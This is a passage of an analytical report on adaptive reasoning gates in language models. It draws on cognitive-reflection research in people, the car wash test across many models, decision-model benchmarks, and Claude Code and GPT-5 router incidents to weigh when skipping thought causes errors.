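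Meyer and Frederick divide the people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem into the "careless", who correct themselves when told they are wrong, and the "hopeless", who don't. Only the careless benefit much from thinking again. Meyer and Frederick also suggest that people check a quick answer only approximately, so a nearly correct answer passes. Consistent with this, as the price difference between the bat and the ball shrank, people slowed down and their success rate rose from 14% to 57%.

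#### The feeling of rightness

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews evidence on how people decide whether to think again. In the usual experiment, participants give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues call this rating the feeling of rightness. When it is strong, people spend little time rethinking and rarely change their answer. They do more of both when it is weak.

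The feeling of rightness depends heavily on how quickly an answer comes to mind, and quick answers feel right whether or not they are correct, so the feeling is unreliable on deceptively easy questions. Most of the evidence is correlational, though, and the feeling might instead depend on how quickly people can enter their answer. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested this in two experiments by varying how long entering the answer took. This had no detectable effect on the feeling of rightness or on how much people reflected, so the speed of thinking of the answer is the more likely cause.

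#### Noticing a conflict

Other evidence suggests that people do sense something wrong with their mistaken answers. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, gave 247 students a set of questions. One described a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo, a randomly chosen member, studies engineering, drinks beer and listens to loud music. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? The description suggests a man, but the numbers strongly favour a woman.

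When the description and the numbers conflicted, students chose the answer that matched the numbers only 20% of the time, compared with 95% when the two agreed. Their confidence was also about 10 points lower on the conflicting questions, even when they got them wrong. De Neys and colleagues found the same drop on a different kind of problem. They conclude that people detect the conflict but fail to resist the tempting answer. The drop was smaller in 13-year-olds (4 points) than in 16-year-olds (10 points), which suggests that the ability to detect the conflict develops with age.

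If a model's confidence dropped in the same way, a gate might be able to use that drop. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the drop would only need to make the gate trigger thinking roughly a third more often on the deceptively easy prompts than on the others.

Two later studies cast doubt on how general this ability is. *The time course of conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Travers, Rolison and Feeney, 2016) tracked how people moved a mouse cursor as they chose an answer. People who chose the correct answer moved towards the tempting one first. But people who chose the tempting answer did not drift towards the correct one, so there was no sign that they doubted their choice.

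Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, found a case in which confidence was misleading. They asked 94 students whether conclusions followed logically from the premises. In one argument, the premises were that any animal with a beak is a bird and that a particular animal is a bird, and the conclusion was that it has a beak. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The table shows the results for invalid arguments like this one and for invalid arguments with obviously false conclusions.

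| Invalid argument | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True-sounding conclusion | 28% | 72 |
| False-sounding conclusion | 51% | 66 |

Students were more confident on the arguments that fooled them more often. Kosourikhina and Handley propose that the invalid arguments felt valid, so a believable conclusion agreed with that feeling and an unbelievable one clashed with it. On this account, people notice disagreement between intuitions rather than wrong answers, so a trap that produces only one strong intuition gives them no warning. A gate that relied on this signal would do worse than a gate with no signal, because it would allocate more thinking to ordinary prompts than to deceptively easy ones.

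Even a correct warning may not prevent a wrong answer. *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* argues that people sometimes explicitly recognise that an intuitive judgment is wrong and keep it anyway. Its four studies include choices in blackjack and a football coaching decision.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

People in these experiments already have an answer when they decide whether to reconsider, but a gate that acts on the first token operates before the model has one. The evidence on people therefore applies more directly to systems that produce a first answer before deciding whether to think further.

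The main cue that misleads people is how quickly an answer comes to them. A language model can't use this cue, because it takes about as long to write a token it is sure of as one it isn't. The nearest equivalent is the probability the model assigned to the answer. Unlike a controller trained against an answer key, the students in these experiments got no feedback on when their confidence was misplaced.

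People and models also skip thinking for different reasons. Ackerman and Thompson describe people as reluctant to put effort into tasks they expect to fail. A gate skips thinking because of its training reward, and a developer can change that by changing how much the reward penalizes thinking. The developer can also measure how much thinking helps by running the model on the same prompts with thinking forced on and forced off. People remember their first answer, so psychologists have to compare different groups or give hints, and neither method cleanly shows what more thinking would have done. For a model, the forced comparisons could show whether its errors on a set of traps are "careless" or "hopeless" in Meyer and Frederick's sense.

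Models and people may fall for different questions. The bat-and-ball problem is famous, so a model has probably seen its solution many times in training and may answer 5 cents immediately. A deceptively easy version for such a model might keep the total at $1.10 but say that the bat costs exactly $1.00. Most people would correctly answer 10 cents, while a model that recalled the famous puzzle would answer 5. Thinking may not help, because the model may work through the familiar solution to the original problem.

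## Recorded costs of skipping thought

A wrong answer from a model that didn't think is a harmful skip only if thinking would have corrected it. Most published failures don't include a run with thinking for comparison. Some come from a question about a car wash that circulated widely in early 2026, and others come from benchmarks or complaints about commercial products.

### Walking to the car wash

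The question describes someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original social media post recommended walking.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times through Opper, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Thirty-three models never chose driving, and five always did. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose driving.

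The test included separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 chose driving in eight of ten runs and Kimi K2 in two. Without it, neither model ever chose driving. Every model also had to fill in a field explaining its choice, so even the non-reasoning versions wrote a little. If the two Grok versions are otherwise alike, thinking raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth $1 and tokens cost $20 per million, that gain would justify up to 40,000 tokens of thinking, far more than such a short question should need.

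Christopher Horrocks asked a similar question in the companies' chat apps in May 2026, running each setting once (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). The table combines his results with Wunderlich's.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0 correct | 8 correct | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 correct | 2 correct | 10 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 | Wrong | Right | 1 |
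| GPT-5.4 | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Qwen Max-Preview | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Right | Right | 1 |

The GPT results are weaker evidence than they look. With thinking off, all four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. The answer probably came from one shared source, in which case the four failures count as one. GPT-5.2 also answered correctly with thinking off inside Microsoft Copilot, where Horrocks had added an instruction not to search the web or the user's files.

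He also tested three products that automatically adjust how much they think. Claude's adaptive mode answered correctly on all three models he tried. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in its automatic mode, but it failed in its other modes too, so a better gate wouldn't have helped. Only Grok 4.3's result suggests a fault in the gate. Its automatic mode thought for two seconds and recommended walking. Its Fast mode took four seconds and its Expert mode 23, and both recommended driving. With one run per mode, the difference could be chance. All these tests predate the current Claude and GPT models.

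The gain also depends on the text around the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 runs when its only instruction was a short procedure for reasoning step by step. With the same procedure inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model chose driving in none of 20 runs with one prompt and six of 20 with another. A forced-mode comparison on the bare question may therefore overstate how much thinking would help in a real product.

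On harder questions of this kind, models often fail even when they reason. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the problem with irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the plan in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, rejected it in 23.8%. GLM-5.1 often noticed the problem, but in 86% of those cases it went ahead anyway. These scores don't measure how often thinking helps, because the researchers kept only questions that a strong reasoning model had got wrong, which would have excluded any question that thinking reliably solves.

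### The same question without the trap

A model can also answer "drive" out of habit. The way to check is to change the question so that walking is right, for example by having the user go to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes the two versions as:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability of choosing the action the constraint requires (driving) when the constraint applies, and p_R is the probability of choosing the same action after an edit removes the constraint. A model that always answers "drive" gets every original question right but has S = 0.

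This matters for forced-mode comparisons. Suppose a model always answers "walk" without thinking and "drive" with it. Thinking then appears to raise accuracy by 100 points on the original question, but it lowers accuracy by 100 points on the altered one, so the overall gain is zero if the two questions are equally common.

Li and colleagues measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" when answering immediately, without writing any working. Six of the seven preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away. As the distance grew, their preference for walking fell along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require the car. The car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so these six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The immediate answer seems to depend mostly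 on distance and less on the need for the car.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question. In Wunderlich's test, which required a reason for the choice, it chose driving in only one of ten runs. Writing more may have made the answer worse, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the wording and the distance also differed.

Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in each pair differed by a few words at most, and people confirmed that the edit reversed the right choice. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. They ran ten models on the questions at their default reasoning settings.

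| Model | Constraint applies: right choice | Constraint removed: wrongly applied anyway | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in almost a fifth of cases it applied one that wasn't there. All ten models made the second error more often than the first. The study has no runs with thinking turned off, so it can't show whether thinking would reduce either error.

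*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* comes closest to a forced-mode comparison on altered questions. The thinking models it tested got at most 22% of the altered versions right, much lower than the scores in the table would suggest. Grading may explain some of the gap, because Li and colleagues found that an automatic grader told the constraint marked nearly every correct answer to an altered question as wrong. If the earlier study used a similar grader, its figure is too low.

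Horrocks gives one example of a model mistaking an ordinary question for a famous one. In April 2026, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer to the car wash question in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, the model again described it as a riddle but kept the right answer. He attributes the change to an update, but with only a single run each time, chance would explain it as well. For altered versions of older riddles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, the argument that skipping thought is harmful is still mainly theoretical.

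### Pairs that differ in one detail

The best evidence comes from decision models, which take a description of a situation, a question and a fixed list of answers, and return a probability for each answer. Companies use them inside larger systems, for example to check whether a tool call is allowed. Most answer in a single pass without writing anything.

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, generated 7,800 questions in 13 families and checked every answer with independently written programs. Most of the questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a customer wants the price plus shipping to come to less than 500.84 Swedish kronor, and the price is 476.80. The answer is yes when shipping is 24.03, for a total of 500.83, and no when it is 24.05, for a total of 500.85.

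Perplexity's Decider, a one-pass model with 27 billion parameters, gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so it answered yes to both. That is 50% accuracy on the individual questions, but zero on the benchmark's metric, pair accuracy, which gives credit only if every question in a group is right. Random guessing would score 16.1% pair accuracy across the benchmark.

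*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes decision models trained by the same group. The Instant models answer in one pass. The AutoThink models apply a gate after a one-pass answer, which takes no generated tokens. If the most likely option has a probability below 0.9, they think for up to 4,096 tokens and average the probabilities from before and after thinking, with three quarters of the weight on the latter.

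| Parameters | Instant model | AutoThink model, thinking disabled | AutoThink model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | Not reported | 59.9% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% | 22.3% | 59.9% |
| 27 billion | 75.4% | 48.0% | 86.9% |

AutoThink's pair accuracy is 11.5 to 18.4 points higher than Instant's, but the two models were trained separately and process the prompt differently, so this difference doesn't measure the gain from thinking. A forced-mode comparison within the same AutoThink model does measure it, and the gain is about 38 points at 9 billion parameters and 39 at 27 billion. Thinking corrects many of the mistakes these models make when they answer at once.

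The Instant column shows that some of this gain is available without thinking. At 27 billion parameters, the Instant model scored 27 points higher than the AutoThink model did with thinking disabled, so training a model to answer at once recovered most of the difference. The Instant model also beat the full AutoThink model on six of the 13 families. For example, it scored 98% against 81% on whether an edit to a contract changes the outcome of a case. AutoThink was far ahead on families that require arithmetic or sorting, scoring 88% against 43% on finding the ledger entry that doesn't match and 84% against 36% on working out who is next in a queue.

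#### How many skips were harmful

The 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model answered 39% of the 7,800 questions without thinking and got 96% of those right, so skipping thought hurt on at most about 120 questions. On the other 61%, thinking raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 wrong answers and turning 94 right ones wrong. Averaged over all the questions, thinking added about 22 percentage points of accuracy and used 304 tokens per question. At the usual $20 per million tokens and $1 per correct answer, the model spends 0.6 cents per question to gain 22 cents.

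About three quarters of the model's 470 errors came after it had thought, so better thinking would now help it more than a better gate. A gate based on confidence would do worse with other one-pass models. Perplexity's Decider had a confidence of at least 0.9 in a third of its 1,294 wrong answers, and a threshold of 0.9 would skip thinking on all of those.

Zhuang and colleagues also trained the four-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every token beyond a set length. With the limit at 512 tokens, its reasoning became about half as long and its pair accuracy fell from 60.4% to 52.9%. Its accuracy barely changed on 2,986 ordinary questions from the kind of data it was trained on, so a developer who tested it only on those questions would have missed the harm.

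Scores on the 35 public test sets that accompany the benchmark hide the difference in the same way. On these sets, the 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model thought on about two thirds of the questions and scored 58.9, while the Instant model scored 59.4.

#### What models still miss

The one-pass models fail almost completely on a few kinds of detail. Of the four that Zhuang and colleagues compared most closely, none got more than 5% of the pairs right when the decisive detail was the total price or the minimum discount, and all four scored zero when it was the current time in a queue. AutoThink scored 57% on total price, 76% on minimum discount and 85% on current time, so total price is still a weak point even with thinking.

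Large general-purpose models also do badly without thinking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.3% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.9%, both below random guessing, because a model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair always fails that pair. Neither model was tested with thinking on. GLM-5.3, which can't turn thinking off, was tested at two effort levels on 1,296 of the questions. Its pair accuracy rose from 81.5% at low effort to 93.5% at high effort, and its average reasoning length rose from 121 to 265 tokens. The high-effort run also had a larger output limit and different sampling settings, which may account for some of the improvement. At high effort, the model still failed about 12% of the hardest groups.

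The researchers tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so their results don't show which of these pairs the strongest current models miss. They built both the benchmark and the models that score highest on it, though they say they didn't use the benchmark to make training decisions.

#### Ordinary decisions

Thinking matters less on a more typical mixture of decisions. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that thinking added six to nine points to the accuracy of the open models it ran both with and without thinking. Without thinking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked first or second in all three subject areas.

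*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial one-pass decision model, on questions sorted by how many thinking tokens they needed. Its accuracy fell from 99% on questions that needed fewer than 250 tokens to 50% on those that needed more than 4,000, a decline the average doesn't show. Qwen3.8-27B with thinking stayed above 94%. These are two different models, so thinking may not account for the whole gap.

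How often a model can safely skip thinking depends on how well it can identify which of its quick answers are right. In *ThinkJev*, the developer limits errors to 5% of the answers given without thinking. Within that limit, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of questions this way, with an actual error rate of 3.9%. The 4B version could answer only 6.5%, and the 9B version none. A gate held to this limit would turn on thinking for at least three quarters of the questions, even with the largest model.

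### Invented details in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In early 2026 many users complained that its work had got worse, and some gave Anthropic the IDs of sessions that had gone wrong. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, read five transcripts and replied on Hacker News as bcherny.

He reported that the model had invented details on some turns, including a payment company's API version, the end of a commit identifier and a list of software packages. It had done no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Every request in these sessions was set to high effort. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns and said that his team was investigating.

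This is the most direct account from a developer of a gate skipping thought when it shouldn't have, but Cherny didn't report a forced-mode comparison, in which the same turns are rerun with thinking on. He also didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct. In a long session most of them may have been, since many steps are as simple as opening a file. Users sent in these five transcripts because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

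Thinking alone might not have fixed the errors either. A model can't work out the end of a commit identifier by reasoning, because the characters are effectively random. Thinking could remind the model that it doesn't know the identifier and has to look it up. The errors may therefore have come from skipping the lookup. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* points to a similar risk in a later model. It reports that the model searches the web and connected files less often than its predecessor and is more likely to answer from what it already has, and it advises users to name the source they want the model to consult.

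A hypothetical example shows how a rate would be useful. Suppose the model skips thinking on 100 turns and invents details in three of them. At $20 per million tokens, thinking for 1,000 tokens on each turn would cost $2. If that prevented all three errors, the cost would be 67 cents per error, very little compared with the time a programmer might lose to a false identifier. If it prevented none, the $2 would be wasted. We can't tell from Cherny's comment which case is closer to the truth.

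#### Three other causes

On 23 April, Anthropic published a detailed explanation of the complaints, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It blamed three changes to the product:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The model thought less for users who kept the default |
| A bug deleted earlier thinking on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The model lost track of why it had made its earlier choices |
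| A new instruction limited the length of the model's visible text | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

None of these is a decision by the model to skip thinking. The lower default doesn't explain Cherny's transcripts, because those sessions ran at high effort. The bug was still active when he wrote and might have contributed, since a model that had looked up a version number and then lost the reasoning that mentioned it could well have made one up. But the bug deleted old thinking, and Cherny was describing turns on which the model produced no new thinking.

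In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't mention adaptive thinking or turns without reasoning, so it neither confirms nor withdraws what Cherny wrote. In an earlier comment, posted as bcherny, he had said that adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February and tends to work better than fixed budgets.

Cherny also told users how to turn adaptive thinking off and force a fixed budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference. Another said that results were just as poor, and described a session in which Claude repeatedly corrected itself before finding the answer. Neither had compared the same turn in both modes. Newer Claude models reject fixed budgets, so the workaround no longer works on them.

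Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users then complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternative easier to see.

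### The GPT-5 router

The day after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model's automatic router had been out of order for part of the previous day, and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Altman's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish results for the same prompts with the router working. The case also differs from a single hybrid model skipping thought, because a misrouted prompt went to a different model.

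Once the router worked, it greatly increased the use of reasoning. Altman said a few days later that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before the router, nearly all free users had apparently stayed with ChatGPT's default fast model, whether or not their questions needed more reasoning.

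More reasoning also raised OpenAI's costs and made users wait longer, and in December OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users. Without measurements of how much thinking improved the answers to their prompts, we can't tell whether the router chose badly or chose well but cost more than OpenAI was still willing to spend. After the change, these users had to choose reasoning themselves when skipping it would be harmful.

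### Where skipping costs most

There seems to be no published comparison of models with thinking on and off for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending a payment, so the argument for thinking rests on how much a mistake could cost. If a mistaken deletion does $1,000 of damage and 2,000 tokens of thinking lower its probability from 1% to 0.5%, the thinking saves $5 on average and costs 4 cents. The nearest test is the *DecisionPivot* family in which a model judges whether a series of file operations, some of them deletions, leaves everything as required. The 27-billion-parameter AutoThink model scored 94% on it and the Instant model 81%, but that again compares two separately trained models.

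The risk is especially high for agents, because Claude often does no thinking on requests that only process a tool's result, and one of those requests may trigger the deletion.

The table ranks the kinds of prompt by the strength of the evidence that thinking would have prevented the errors.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Evidence that thinking would have helped | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that turn on one computed detail | Does the price plus shipping stay under the limit? | Forced-mode comparison on 7,800 questions, with gains of 38 to 39 points in pair accuracy | Strong for two small open models, untested on leading commercial ones |
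| Hidden constraints | Should I walk or drive to the car wash? | Grok 4.1 improved from 0 to 8 correct runs out of 10, while several other models failed in both modes | Moderate for some models |
| Altered familiar problems | A well-known puzzle with its usual catch removed | Few comparisons, and thinking models often give the answer to the familiar version | Weak and mixed |
| Exact facts that need a lookup | The identifier of a code commit | Five Claude Code transcripts, with no reruns | Weak, and the lookup may matter more than the thinking |
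| Irreversible actions | Delete these files | No direct test | An argument from the stakes only |
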